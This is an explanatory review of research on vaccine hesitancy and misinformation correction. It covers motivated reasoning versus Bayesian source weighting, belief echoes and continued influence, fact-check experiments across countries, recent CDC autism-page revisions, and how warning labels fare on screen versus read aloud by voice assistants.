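Hornsey and colleagues call these underlying motives "attitude roots". On this view, the arguments people give are like leaves, and a doctor who refutes one argument does not remove the root. For *A taxonomy of anti-vaccination arguments from a systematic literature review*, Fasce and colleagues (2023) reviewed 152 scientific articles, grouped the arguments they found and traced them to 11 roots. They then checked the scheme against misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines.

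*Difficulties faced by physicians from four European countries in rebutting antivaccination arguments* gives the full list: conspiracy thinking, distrust, unwarranted beliefs, worldview and politics, religious concerns, moral concerns, fear and phobias, distorted perception of risk, selfishness, epistemic relativism (roughly, the idea that there is no single truth about vaccines) and reactance. It puts the number of arguments at over 2,000.

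However, a doctor can't infer the root from the argument alone. A patient who talks about a secret plot to control the population may be suspicious by nature, or may mainly fear losing their freedom. *Psychological profiles of anti-vaccination argument endorsement* acknowledges this overlap and adds that people may not know their own motives. The scheme also doesn't clearly cover the man who wanted to wait in January 2021. A doctor using it might attribute his doubt to distrust or a distorted perception of risk, when the most useful response would have been to tell him what the trials had and had not measured.

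### Defending a conclusion

Motivated reasoning is one explanation of why people's accuracy ratings follow their prior beliefs. On this account, people start with a conclusion they want to keep and judge evidence by whether it supports that conclusion. Someone who distrusts vaccines, for example, accepts a friend's story about a sick baby without much thought but searches a large study until they find a flaw.

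In 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge reported experiments on how people's convictions affect their judgment of arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They spent longer on opposing arguments, largely to find fault with them, and tended to read arguments for their own side when given a choice. The effects were clearest among people who knew a lot about politics, so a lack of information is very unlikely to have been the cause.

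This account would explain why the mother who avoids artificial substances might reject a smart speaker's answer when she asks whether MMR is safe and hears that it is. Accepting the answer would make her wonder whether she had left her son unprotected for years, and what her friends would think if she changed her mind. So she looks for a reason to reject it, remembers that drug companies make money from vaccines, and rates the answer "not very accurate". If the speaker had told her that MMR was dangerous, she might not have thought about drug companies' profits.

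The needle finding may be the best evidence for motivated reasoning in the 24-country survey. A dislike of needles has no bearing on whether a vaccine is safe, so a person who only weighed evidence would have no reason to connect the two. But someone who dreads injections has a motive to believe that vaccines are dangerous, because that belief gives them a respectable reason to avoid vaccination. The link is weak, though, and it might instead arise because people who avoid clinics have had fewer conversations with doctors who could reassure them.

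Rossen and colleagues cite an experiment on the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cervical cancer. Dan Kahan and colleagues found that people were more likely to dismiss information about the vaccine's safety and effectiveness when the framing clashed with their worldview. These people seem to be protecting their values, but a clash of values can also make a speaker seem less trustworthy, and discounting a speaker you distrust is not necessarily biased.

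### Weighing a claim by its source

The Bayesian account starts from that last point. Bayes' rule is a formula for how much evidence should change a belief. The change depends on how likely the claim seemed beforehand and how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a vaccine is safe, and an assistant tells her that it is. She thinks the assistant would say this 95% of the time if the vaccine were safe and 20% of the time if it were not. Her new belief should be

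(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.285 / 0.425 = 0.67

So she goes from 30% to about 67%, and now thinks the vaccine is probably safe.

Now suppose that she thinks Amazon would have the assistant call the vaccine safe almost regardless: 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. Then

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.285 / 0.915 = 0.31

Her belief barely changes, even if she is unbiased, because she would have expected to hear almost the same thing whether or not the claim was true. A listener who jumped to 67% on the word of such an assistant would be gullible.

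Some listeners may go further and treat reassurance as a bad sign. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that people with a conspiratorial worldview may take official agreement about vaccines as proof of a conspiracy. In Bayesian terms, they think officials are more likely to insist a vaccine is safe when they have something to hide. If a listener thought officials had an 80% chance of calling a safe vaccine safe and a 95% chance of calling an unsafe one safe, hearing "the vaccine is safe" would lower that listener's belief in its safety from 30% to 27%.

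The table gives the results for this listener and for another who starts out 90% sure that the vaccine is safe.

| What the listener thinks of the assistant | Starts at 30% | Starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right (95% if safe, 20% if not) | 67% | 98% |
| Says "safe" almost regardless (95%, 90%) | 31% | 90% |
| Says "safe" more often when it is not (80%, 95%) | 27% | 88% |

If a researcher asked these listeners how accurate the answer was, their honest ratings would reflect their updated confidence in the vaccine. In every row, the person who started out more confident would give the higher rating. The doubter in the first row would still rate the answer lower than the supporter would, even after more than doubling her confidence. Unbiased listeners would therefore produce a correlation between beliefs and ratings like the one in the Alexa study.

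Two people's beliefs can also move apart after the same answer. If both start at 30%, one who thinks the assistant is usually right ends up at 67%, while one who suspects a cover-up ends up at 27%. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in 2014 that such polarization can be consistent with Bayes' rule, because people bring different background beliefs to the same evidence.

An answer can also change how much a listener trusts the assistant. Suppose the listener who starts at 30% gives a 50% chance that the assistant is usually right and a 50% chance that it says "safe" almost regardless of the truth. After hearing "safe", she should lower the chance that it is usually right to about 32%, because a reliable assistant would probably have given her a different answer. If the listener who starts at 90% is equally unsure about the assistant, the same answer lowers that chance only to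 48%. It follows from the arithmetic that both listeners judge the assistant partly by whether it agrees with them, even though this looks like prejudice.

None of this makes the starting belief sensible. Bayes' rule determines how far a person should move from 30%, but they may have got to 30% by believing a rumour. The account can also make almost any reaction look reasonable if a researcher is free to decide afterwards how little the listener must have trusted the source.

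### Supporters of vaccines filter too

Both explanations apply equally to people who support vaccines. In the Alexa experiment, participants who planned to be vaccinated tended to doubt the true statement that people could still catch COVID-19 within a year of vaccination. In a study of warning labels, vaccine supporters also doubted a true statement from the CDC.

Imagine a man who has just booked his first dose and gives that statement a 10% chance of being true. An assistant he considers usually right, with the same 95% and 20% as before, tells him it is true. His belief should rise to

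(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.095 / 0.275 = 0.35

His belief is now much closer to the truth, but he still thinks the statement is more likely false than true, so he might well choose "not very accurate". Motivated reasoning would also explain his rating, since he has been looking forward to the end of the pandemic and doesn't want to hear that the vaccine might not protect him.

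Neither explanation gives a reason to treat this man as open-minded and the hesitant listener as closed-minded. If the man then assumes he can't be infected, he may visit an elderly relative while he has a cough.

### How an experiment could separate the explanations

Playing the same answer to supporters and opponents and comparing their ratings will not show why the ratings differ. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand made a similar criticism of research on political bias in 2020. People on opposite sides of an issue differ in what they want to be true, but also in what they already believe and whom they trust, and any of these could explain the difference in ratings.

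A better experiment would randomly assign people a motive. Researchers could invent a vaccine for a fictional virus, tell everyone that 30% of such vaccines turn out to be safe, and show them the assistant's record, with the same 95% and 20% as before. A coin toss would decide whether each participant wins $20 if the vaccine proves safe or $20 if it proves unsafe. After hearing the assistant call the vaccine safe, participants would estimate the chance that the assistant's answer is right.

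If people only weigh evidence, both groups should give the same average, ideally about 67%. If they engage in motivated reasoning, the averages should differ, perhaps 75% among those hoping for a safe vaccine and 55% among those hoping for an unsafe one. The coin toss rules out differences in prior belief or trust as the cause. The researchers could then offer some participants a further payment for an accurate estimate, which should narrow the gap if wishful thinking caused it.

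Twenty dollars is a poor substitute for a conviction, so researchers could instead recruit people who differ in how strongly they feel about actual vaccines. Before playing the assistant's answer, they would ask each person how likely the vaccine is to be safe, and how often the assistant would call it safe if it were and if it were not. From those three numbers, they could calculate how confident each person should be after hearing the answer. Suppose the mother who avoids artificial substances gives 30%, 95% and 20%. If the assistant then calls the vaccine safe, her belief that it is safe should rise to 67%. If it rises only to 40%, she is 27 points below what her own estimates imply.

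Some of that shortfall might have nothing to do with vaccines, because many people are bad at this kind of arithmetic. To check, the researchers would need to give her the same numbers about something she doesn't care about, such as whether a brand of paint is waterproof. If she fell 20 points short on the paint, only the remaining 7 points could reflect her feelings about vaccines.

Even this design would miss earlier bias. A participant may have decided years ago that health agencies lie because they kept telling her things she didn't want to hear. She would then report very low trust, and her small change of mind would match the Bayesian prediction. Following people for several years and asking repeatedly about both vaccines and trust would better show which changed first.

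### When an official source changes its answer

The Alexa researchers could treat what the CDC and the manufacturers published as accurate. Anyone repeating the experiment now with a question about autism would find that hard to do.

Until November 2025, CDC's page on vaccines and autism said that studies had shown no link between them. The agency changed it on 19 November, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*. In the new version of *Autism and Vaccines*, CDC said that "vaccines do not cause autism" was "not an evidence-based claim" because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. It kept those words as a heading, with an asterisk. According to a note, the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, the chair of the Senate health committee.

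Disability Scoop's *CDC Faces Renewed Criticism Over Stance On Autism, Vaccines* (2026) reports that in July 2026 CDC replaced the note with one stating that scientists "have not identified the root causes of autism", and left the rest of the page unchanged. Cassidy called the edit progress but said the page was still wrong. Helen Tager-Flusberg, who leads a coalition of more than 300 autism scientists, told the same outlet that the page "misrepresents the evidence" and that much is known about autism's causes, which are mainly genetic. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* describes another problem that remained after the revision.

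The phrase "not ruled out" sets a standard that no vaccine could meet. A study can show that any effect is smaller than a certain size, but not that it is exactly zero. The CDC also relies on older reviews that found too little research to accept or reject a link to autism for some infant vaccines, such as the one for diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Too little research on a vaccine is a reason to study it, not evidence that it causes autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has had such research under way, and that by August it had produced no evidence of a link.

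A voice assistant could quote this official page accurately and still give a parent an incomplete answer. If she asks whether vaccines cause autism, it could read her the heading, which plainly denies it, or the first key point, which casts doubt on that denial. If she asks about MMR in particular, it could quote a third passage, in which CDC accepts that reviews found "no association" with "a high strength of evidence" before listing objections to the studies. On a screen she could see that these passages conflict, but the assistant would probably read her only one.

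The answer also depends on the date of the text. An assistant that used a copy of the page from before November 2025 would give the older, more accurate answer but misreport CDC's current position. If it looked up the page today, it would report that position correctly but could mislead her about autism.

Personal conviction makes perceived accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose a voice assistant tells a user that, according to the CDC, studies have not ruled out a link between vaccines and autism. If she rates that "very accurate", she may mean that the CDC does say this, or that vaccines might well cause autism. A researcher would need to ask about these two beliefs separately.

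*One Year In* (2026), a poll of 2,205 US adults conducted in March and April by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that 50% trusted the CDC's health recommendations, down from 77% a year earlier. Republican voters were the only group whose trust rose, from 63% to 67%, according to PBS News' *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC’s public health recommendations* (2026). KFF's *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA to Make Recommendations* (2026) found that 56% of adults had little or no confidence in federal health agencies on childhood vaccine schedules.

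The partisan split may reflect motivated reasoning, with people trusting whichever agency their own party runs, but it may also reflect what people already believed about vaccines. Someone confident that vaccines don't cause autism had good reason to trust CDC less after it cast doubt on that, while someone who had always suspected a link had reason to trust it more. We can't separate these explanations using the polls, or tell how much of the fall in trust was due to the autism page. CDC had also announced a shorter list of recommended childhood vaccines in January, which a federal judge later blocked.

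An assistant could quote a different official source. In the Harvard poll, 70% trusted their local health agency and 66% trusted their state's. But these sources may now contradict CDC. CIDRAP, a research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports in *New CDC director faces first major test before she even begins work* that President Trump's order in August called for children to receive fewer vaccines, and that New York officials responded that they would not change their policy. A parent in New York who asks which vaccines her baby needs may eventually get different official answers from her state and from Washington.

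A better-known name also wouldn't help the listener who thinks the assistant would call any vaccine safe. She needs some sign that it would tell her if a vaccine were unsafe. An answer that volunteered the common side effects and the rare serious ones might provide it. If such an answer lowered her estimate of how often the assistant would call an unsafe vaccine safe from 90% to 50%, the same reassurance would raise her confidence that the vaccine is safe from 30% to 45%, rather than to 31%.

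## Belief echoes: what remains after a correction is accepted

Emily Thorson described belief echoes, the lasting effects of a corrected claim on people's attitudes, in her doctoral dissertation, *Belief Echoes* (2013). Her definition covers only people who fully believe the correction. A listener who doubts the correction has no belief echo in this sense, because she still believes the false claim at least in part.

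### False accusations against politicians

Thorson (2016), in *Belief Echoes*, an article with the same title as the dissertation, reported three experiments in which negative political information kept affecting people's attitudes after they learned it was false. Some participants read a false story that a fictional candidate had accepted donations from a convicted felon, and then read a correction. They rated the candidate lower than a control group that never saw the story, according to Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025) in *Did he or didn't he?*, a study of how retracted claims affect impressions of a person.

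Echoes also appeared when the correction came immediately, which Thorson calls the "gold standard" of fact-checking. Participants had no time to repeat the story to friends or form other opinions based on it, so delayed correction can't fully explain the echoes.

### A feeling or an inference

An echo can arise automatically. A voter reads that a candidate took money from a felon and feels a flash of dislike. A moment later she reads that the story is false, and she stops believing it. When someone asks what she thinks of the candidate, she relies on her feeling about the name instead of reviewing the evidence, and the accusation affected that feeling more than the correction did. Thorson calls this an affective belief echo. The process is largely unconscious, so the voter may be unable to say why she dislikes the candidate.

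An echo can also come from deliberate reasoning, and Thorson calls this kind a cognitive belief echo. The voter accepts that the felon never gave the candidate any money, but thinks nobody would make up such a story about an honest politician. She concludes that the candidate has probably done something else wrong.

This kind of reasoning can be sound. Suppose the voter thinks that 20% of candidates are corrupt, and that corrupt candidates attract false accusations twice as often as honest ones (30% against 15%), perhaps because they make more enemies. By Bayes' rule, learning that someone has falsely accused a candidate should raise her estimate that the candidate is corrupt to

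(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33

If she thought that accusers targeted honest and corrupt candidates equally often, her estimate should stay at 20%. In an experiment, the researchers make up the accusation and randomly choose who reads it, so it isn't evidence about the candidate, but participants don't know that.

In her dissertation, Thorson concludes that affective echoes occur across party lines, while cognitive echoes are more likely when the false claim fits a person's existing political views. But Mickelberg and colleagues report that the felon story lowered ratings only when the candidate belonged to the party the participant opposed. If immediate dislike were enough to lower ratings, participants should have rated their own party's candidate lower too. Inference explains the reported result more easily than feeling does, although party loyalty may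 have prevented the dislike.

The two kinds of echo might call for different conversations with parents. A mother who accepts that MMR does not cause autism may still feel sick when she remembers a video of a crying baby, and a relaxed visit to the clinic might help her. Another mother who also accepts this may still think that so many parents must have had some reason to complain, and her doctor could ask what else she suspects.

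### Which difference is the echo

In this invented example, researchers randomly divide 600 parents into three groups of 200 and tell all of them about a new flu vaccine. The first group hears nothing more. The second hears that a batch contained mould, and then that this was a mistake because the laboratory had mixed up its samples. The third hears about the mould but gets no correction until the study is over. During the study, all the parents rate the mould claim from 1 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true), and the vaccine from 0 (very unfavourable) to 100 (very favourable).

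| What parents heard | Belief in the mould claim | Attitude to the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | 1.4 | 70 |
| Claim, then correction | 1.4 | 64 |
| Claim only | 2.9 | 52 |

The echo is the difference in attitude between parents who never heard the claim and parents who heard it corrected:

70 − 64 = 6 points

The correction recovered 12 points, from 52 to 64, which is two thirds of the 18-point harm. Without the no-claim group, researchers would find the same benefit but couldn't tell whether 64 was a full recovery.

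The belief ratings matter just as much. Suppose the corrected group had rated the mould claim 1.9 instead of 1.4. In the group that heard no correction, belief was 1.5 points higher than among parents who never heard the claim, and attitudes were 18 points lower, or 12 points for each point of belief. At that rate, the extra half point of belief in the corrected group would account for the whole 6-point gap in attitudes. Parents would feel worse about the vaccine because some still suspected mould, and a belief echo would not be needed to explain the gap.

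If researchers tried to solve this by leaving out parents who rejected the correction, they would probably underestimate the echo. Parents who accept the correction probably liked vaccines more to begin with, and they would be compared with the whole no-claim group.

Thorson says that belief echoes raise ethical concerns about correcting false claims in public, since a correction can introduce a claim to people who had never heard it. In the invented example, an article that repeats the mould story in order to correct it would move a parent who already believed the story from 52 to 64, and a parent who knew nothing of it from 70 to 64. If h is the share of readers who already believed it, the article improves the average attitude only when

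12 × h > 6 × (1 − h)

or when h is above one third. A newspaper might reasonably ignore a rumour that only a few people have heard, and correct one that is everywhere. Attitudes to the vaccine are not the only consideration, though. Thorson also found that politicians pay a price for making false claims, and saw evidence that fact-checking can increase trust in the media.

### Reasoning, forgetting and refusing to believe

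Psychologists had studied a related problem, the continued influence effect, before Thorson's work. In a typical experiment, people read that carelessly stored flammable materials caused a warehouse fire, and later read that this was wrong. When asked why the fire spread so quickly, many still mention the materials. One explanation is that the correction leaves a gap in their account of the fire, and they prefer a complete but wrong account to an incomplete one. Giving them another cause, such as arson, can remove the effect. A correction may leave a similar gap for a mother whose son showed signs of autism soon after his MMR vaccination. It might help her to hear that such signs often become noticeable at about the age when children get the vaccine.

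Continued influence is the lasting effect of corrected misinformation on how people reason about what happened, while a belief echo is its lasting effect on how favourably they feel. In practice the terms overlap. The review chapter *Misinformation and Its Correction* (2020) counts lasting effects on attitudes as continued influence, and Mickelberg and colleagues classify Thorson's result the same way.

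Continued influence can also occur when people don't believe the correction. In an experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky about a minibus accident, over 40% of participants who remembered the correction did not believe it. Those who disbelieved it relied on the false detail about as much as people who had never received a correction. Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues cite this result in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* and add another process, in which people accept a correction at first but later drift back towards their old belief.

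They call this belief regression. They had 612 US adults rate 16 false and 16 true statements from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). One false statement was that mercury in vaccines can cause harm. About two thirds then read explanations of which statements were true and which were false. For the mercury claim, they read that the type used in vaccines leaves the body quickly, unlike the toxic type that builds up. Everyone rated the statements again straight away and a month later.

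The researchers measure regression as

b = (d − i) / (p − i)

where p is the rating before the correction, i the rating immediately after it and d the rating after the delay. A woman who rates the mercury claim 7, then 2, then 4 a month later has a b of (4 − 2) / (7 − 2) = 0.4, so she has lost 40% of the original change.

Memory accounted for 66% of the variation in regression, after the researchers allowed for measurement error. The proportion of people who remembered that a claim was false but believed it anyway stayed about the same over the month, while the proportion who forgot quadrupled. By the end of the month, 57% of those who believed a false statement thought the researchers had presented it as true. Part of this link may arise because people who can't remember what the researchers told them guess from what they now believe. The order of the questions about memory and belief didn't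 affect the answers, but that doesn't rule out this kind of guessing.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest repeating corrections to prevent regression. Repeating them would do little for a belief echo, since a person with an echo still knows the claim is false.

Research on vaccine warnings uses Thorson's term more loosely. Sharevski and colleagues apply "belief echo" to prior beliefs that persist despite a warning, as in their study of labels on tweets. But a man who thinks COVID-19 vaccines are dangerous and dismisses a label has not accepted any correction, and his attitude stays the same because he still holds that belief.

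### Newer tests

van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Corrections (Partly) Fail*, offer an explanation that falls between Thorson's two routes. People who read that a man committed fraud quickly infer that he is dishonest, without stopping to think about it. A correction that he did not commit the fraud leaves that inference alone, because it doesn't say that he is honest. In the same way, a parent who hears that a vaccine contained mould may decide that the manufacturer is careless, and a correction about one batch would not address that.

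The researchers had 263 American adults read a news article about a fictional fraud, and gave half of them a correction. The correction reduced belief in the fraud more than it reduced readers' inferences about the subject's character and likely behaviour. A second study, with 429 Dutch adults and several forms of correction, had the same result. The American comparison shows that these inferences are harder to reverse than the belief itself. But because everyone in that study read the article, the comparison doesn't show how much worse corrected readers thought of the subject than people who had never heard of any fraud.

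Mickelberg and colleagues did include people who never saw the false claim. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, most of them dull, such as that he likes to sing in the car. Some participants also read an accusation, such as that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. For some of them, a later statement retracted it. Another statement fitted the accusation without proving it, such as that John and his wife had seen a marriage therapist. The researchers thought an accusation might be harder to retract if it fitted other information about John.

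In one of the three experiments, people still thought worse of John after the retraction, but in the other two they fully discounted the accusation. The researchers had found no lasting effect in four earlier experiments, in which participants rated John repeatedly. They suspected that the repeated ratings had drawn attention to the retraction, so in the three new experiments they asked for a single rating at the end. The first of these had about 100 people per group, enough to detect a small-to-medium effect but possibly not a smaller one.

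Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, found a much more consistent effect. In two online experiments, Americans read short biographies of fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each one. The posts accused some candidates of misconduct and then refuted the accusation, accused others without refuting it, and made no accusation against the rest. Every participant saw all three kinds of candidate, so the researchers could compare each person's ratings of falsely accused candidates with that person's ratings of candidates who were not accused.

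Immediately after reading the posts, participants rated the falsely accused candidates lower, by 0.56 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.50 in the other. After 20 to 30 minutes, the difference had shrunk to 0.27 in both. In the second experiment, it was still 0.27 two days later. At that point, participants were also less likely to choose a falsely accused candidate over one nobody had accused.

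The standard deviations describe how much the difference varied from person to person. If it followed a bell curve, about 71% of participants in the first experiment rated the falsely accused candidates lower straight away, and about 61% did so half an hour later. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. Many participants were therefore unaffected or rated those candidates higher.

Forgetting the refutation doesn't seem to explain the result. When Cohen and colleagues counted only candidates whose posts the participant later recognised correctly, a difference in ratings of 0.30 to 0.41 standard deviations remained. But some participants may have remembered the refutation and still thought the accusation was true. The study is therefore good evidence that refuted accusations do lasting damage, but weaker evidence of an echo in Thorson's strict sense.

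People who said they relied on their intuition were more affected, which fits the automatic route. Political orientation made no difference. This does not contradict the party difference in the felon experiment, because the posts contained few clues about any candidate's party.

Perhaps accusations stick to politicians because voters already expect misconduct from them, whereas few people expect an ordinary man like John to have an affair with his best friend's wife. Mickelberg and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Thorson's result. Cohen's design was also more sensitive, because each person rated many candidates.

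### From politicians to vaccines

Participants may know little about a fictional candidate beyond the accusation. A parent has usually heard about vaccines for years, had several herself and talked to other parents about them. One more false claim may barely affect her attitude, so little of its effect would remain as an echo after a correction. She also can't infer other misdeeds from a vaccine's character, because it has none, but she could infer them about its manufacturer or the agency that approved it.

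On the other hand, a parent deciding about her own baby has more at stake than someone rating a fictional politician, and fear may outlast a correction more easily than mild disapproval. A new vaccine is also more like an unknown candidate, since people have few settled opinions about it.

van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Continued influence of misinformation in times of COVID‐19*, came closer to health by testing claims about a fictional German hospital. In the first of two studies, 403 Dutch speakers rated the hospital and then read that it had either the highest COVID-19 recovery rates in Western Europe or the highest death rates. About half of them then read that the authorities had declared the figures wrong, and everyone rated the hospital again. The researchers found that corrected bad news still harmed the hospital's image, while corrected good news left people with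 a worse opinion than they had started with. A second study, with 437 people, had the same pattern.

However, the correction seems to have convinced few readers. On a scale from −5 (certainly not true) to 5 (certainly true), readers who saw the correction rated the article −0.18 on average, compared with 0.28 for those who did not. Readers who are still undecided about whether an article is true don't have a belief echo.

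The size of the changes also suggests that something besides the bad news may have lowered the ratings. On a scale from −5 to 5, people's general impression of the hospital fell by 0.47 after the corrected bad news and by 0.53 after the corrected good news. Expected quality of care fell by 0.88 after the bad news and by 0.58 after the good news. If the bad news alone had caused the lasting harm, ratings should not have fallen this much after the corrected good news. Participants may have become wary of any hospital in a story that had needed correcting, or they may have rated hospitals lower the second time for some unrelated reason. They also rated four other hospitals twice. Those ratings could have revealed a general decline, but the researchers used them only to disguise the purpose of the study.

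Dian van Huijstee later argued in a dissertation, *As a Matter of Fact, Facts Don't Always Matter*, that studies measuring only belief have probably overestimated how well corrections work. In one set of experiments, corrections reduced the perceived truth of a claim more than they reduced negative attitudes, especially when the corrections were strong and included an explanation. The same may well be true of vaccines, but testing this would require all three groups from the mould example.

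### Corrected beliefs and unchanged plans in ten countries

For *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, Porter, Velez and Wood (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in June and July 2021 with 10,600 people. They lived in the United States, two European countries (Germany and France), three in Latin America (Mexico, Brazil and Peru), two in Africa (South Africa and Nigeria) and two in Asia (Indonesia and India).

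Each participant went through three trials, each about a different false claim. Two of the claims were the same in every country: that the Gates Foundation was profiting from COVID-19 vaccines, and that mRNA vaccines alter people's DNA. The third varied by country. In France, for example, it was that vaccinated people were more contagious than unvaccinated people. In each trial, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see nothing, the misinformation alone, or the misinformation followed by a real fact-check. Participants then rated the claim's accuracy on a four-point scale. The researchers asked about attitudes and intentions only after the first trial, so that later claims could not affect those answers.

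| Outcome | Effect of misinformation | Effect of adding a fact-check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of belief (1–4) | −0.09 | +0.16 |
| Attitudes to vaccines | None detected (p = .74) | None detected (p = .98) |
| Intention to be vaccinated | None detected (p = .72) | None detected (p = .43) |

A gain of 0.16 is equivalent to 16 people in every 100 moving one step towards the truth while the rest stay where they were. This is modest but worthwhile for reading a single article. The gain was also larger than the harm done by the misinformation, so people who saw both were slightly more accurate than people who saw neither.

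When the researchers questioned participants again two weeks later in seven of the countries, 39% of the initial gain in accuracy remained. By then everyone who had seen misinformation had received a fact-check, so the researchers could compare the fact-check group only with people who had seen nothing. The fact-check group had been 0.08 points more accurate than those people at first, a smaller gain than the 0.16 in the table, and was 0.03 points more accurate after two weeks. The later figure narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06) and is compatible with anything from no remaining gain to a gain of about 0.06, or three quarters of the original.

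The fact-checks changed what people believed but had no detectable effect on how they felt about vaccines or whether they planned to get one. This may look like a belief echo, but the column for misinformation shows why it isn't. The false claims had not detectably worsened attitudes, so there was no measurable harm for a correction to leave behind. In terms of the mould example, the attitude scores in all three groups would have been about 70, and

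70 − 70 = 0

The study therefore shows that correcting a belief does not necessarily change an intention. One likely reason is that the claims mattered little to people's decisions. Someone who learns that the Gates Foundation makes no money from vaccines, for example, has learned nothing about vaccine safety. Porter and colleagues also point out that participants had already lived through more than a year of the pandemic, so one more false claim may have made no difference. The third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines changed their beliefs least after a fact-check, and misinformation had no detectable effect on them.

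The evidence is stronger for attitudes than for intentions. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.055 standard deviations on attitudes, but an effect on intentions had to be about 0.27 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected. If moving one step towards the truth raised a person's intention by half a standard deviation, the average gain of 0.16 steps would raise intention by only 0.08 standard deviations, which the study would probably have missed. The fact-checks may therefore have persuaded a few people to get vaccinated without the researchers detecting it.

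The same researchers also found that corrections changed beliefs but not intentions in earlier US experiments with 5,075 people, reported in *Factual Corrections Eliminate False Beliefs About COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021). In the experiment in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who saw anti-vaccine headlines twice judged them more accurate than people who saw them once did, but their vaccination plans showed no clear change. Across nearly a thousand participants, the perceived accuracy of the false headlines had almost no correlation with intention (r = −.02). If believing a headline has so little to do with someone's plans, we shouldn't expect correcting it to change those plans much.

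### When misinformation did lower intention

Sahil Loomba and colleagues reached a different result in 2021. In their randomized trial in the UK and the US, people saw five social media posts containing misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. Afterwards, slightly fewer of them said they would "definitely" get vaccinated, according to the American Psychological Association's *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, which describes the average effect of misinformation on intentions as small.

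Loomba and colleagues' participants saw five posts, while those in the ten-country study had seen at most one false claim when asked about their intentions. Timing may also have mattered, because Loomba and colleagues ran their trial in September 2020, when no COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public in either country and many people were still undecided.

The two results may not conflict. Suppose misinformation makes 6 people in every 100 drop from the top answer on a seven-point scale to the one below. The share giving the top answer falls by six percentage points, which a health agency would notice, but the average falls by only 0.06 points. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is 0.03 standard deviations. This is about a ninth of the smallest effect that Porter and colleagues' ten-country study could reliably detect, so they could easily have missed it.

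Loomba and colleagues tested misinformation, not corrections, so their trial does not demonstrate a belief echo either. It does suggest that some false claims can lower people's intention to be vaccinated, at least for a new vaccine. Testing whether a correction fully restores that intention would raise an ethical problem, because if echoes exist, some participants would leave less willing to be vaccinated than when they arrived. Researchers could avoid this by asking about an imaginary vaccine. In another experiment that the American Psychological Association describes, people who had read an anti-vaccine conspiracy theory said they were less likely to immunise a fictitious child against a new disease. Adding a group that reads the theory and then a convincing correction would show whether any of that reluctance remains once people accept that the theory is false.

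## Warning labels on screen and read aloud

The warnings Twitter put on posts about COVID-19 vaccines were much shorter than the fact-checks in the ten-country experiment, which explained why a claim was wrong. The most common kind of warning did not say that anything was wrong.

These warnings were soft moderation, which Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, contrasts with hard moderation, the removal of posts or accounts. There were two kinds. A warning tag appeared below the tweet, with an exclamation mark and a link reading "Get the facts about COVID-19". A warning cover hid the tweet until the reader chose to see it. The cover began "This Tweet violated the Twitter Rules about spreading misleading and potentially harmful information", then said that Twitter had left the tweet up because it might be in the public interest.

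The cover is close to a correction, though it doesn't identify which part of the tweet is misleading. The tag is hardly a correction, because a reader who sees "Get the facts about COVID-19" under a tweet about a vaccine death might take it as a warning or might think Twitter adds the link to every post on the subject.

### The same two tweets with and without a label

In *Misinformation Warning Labels*, Sharevski, Jachim and colleagues (2021) tested warning labels on screen and read aloud with 319 US Twitter users. They ran the study in January and February 2021, the same weeks as the DePaul group's study of reworded Alexa answers. They used two tweets. The misleading one said that a New York Times article quoted doctors who thought mRNA vaccines might cause a blood disorder, and that this disorder had killed a Florida doctor after a Pfizer injection. The true one gave CDC guidance about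 the second dose for people who had a serious reaction to the first.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of two tweets with a tag, a cover or no label. Both tweets came from invented accounts that looked verified, and both showed thousands of likes and retweets. Participants rated the tweet's accuracy on the four-point scale.

For *Two Truths and a Lie*, Donald Gover and Filipo Sharevski repeated the experiment with 304 people who used both Twitter and Alexa. This time participants heard recordings of Alexa reading the tweets and warnings.

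| Label, compared with no label | On screen | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Tag on the misleading tweet | No significant difference (p = .217) | No significant difference (p = .917) |
| Cover on the misleading tweet | Rated less accurate (p = .004) | No significant difference (p = .889) |
| Tag on the true tweet | No significant difference (p = .063) | No significant difference (p = .490) |
| Cover on the true tweet | No significant difference (p = .087) | Rated less accurate (p = .002) |

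On screen, people typically rated the misleading tweet "somewhat accurate" without a label and "not very accurate" behind a cover. To judge the size of this difference, we can again count pairs of people, one from each group. With about 53 people per group, there are 53 × 53 = 2,809 pairs, and the reported U of 1841 means the person who saw no label gave the higher rating in about 66% of them. This effect is moderate, about as large as that of the invented vaccine lottery on ratings of Alexa's answer.

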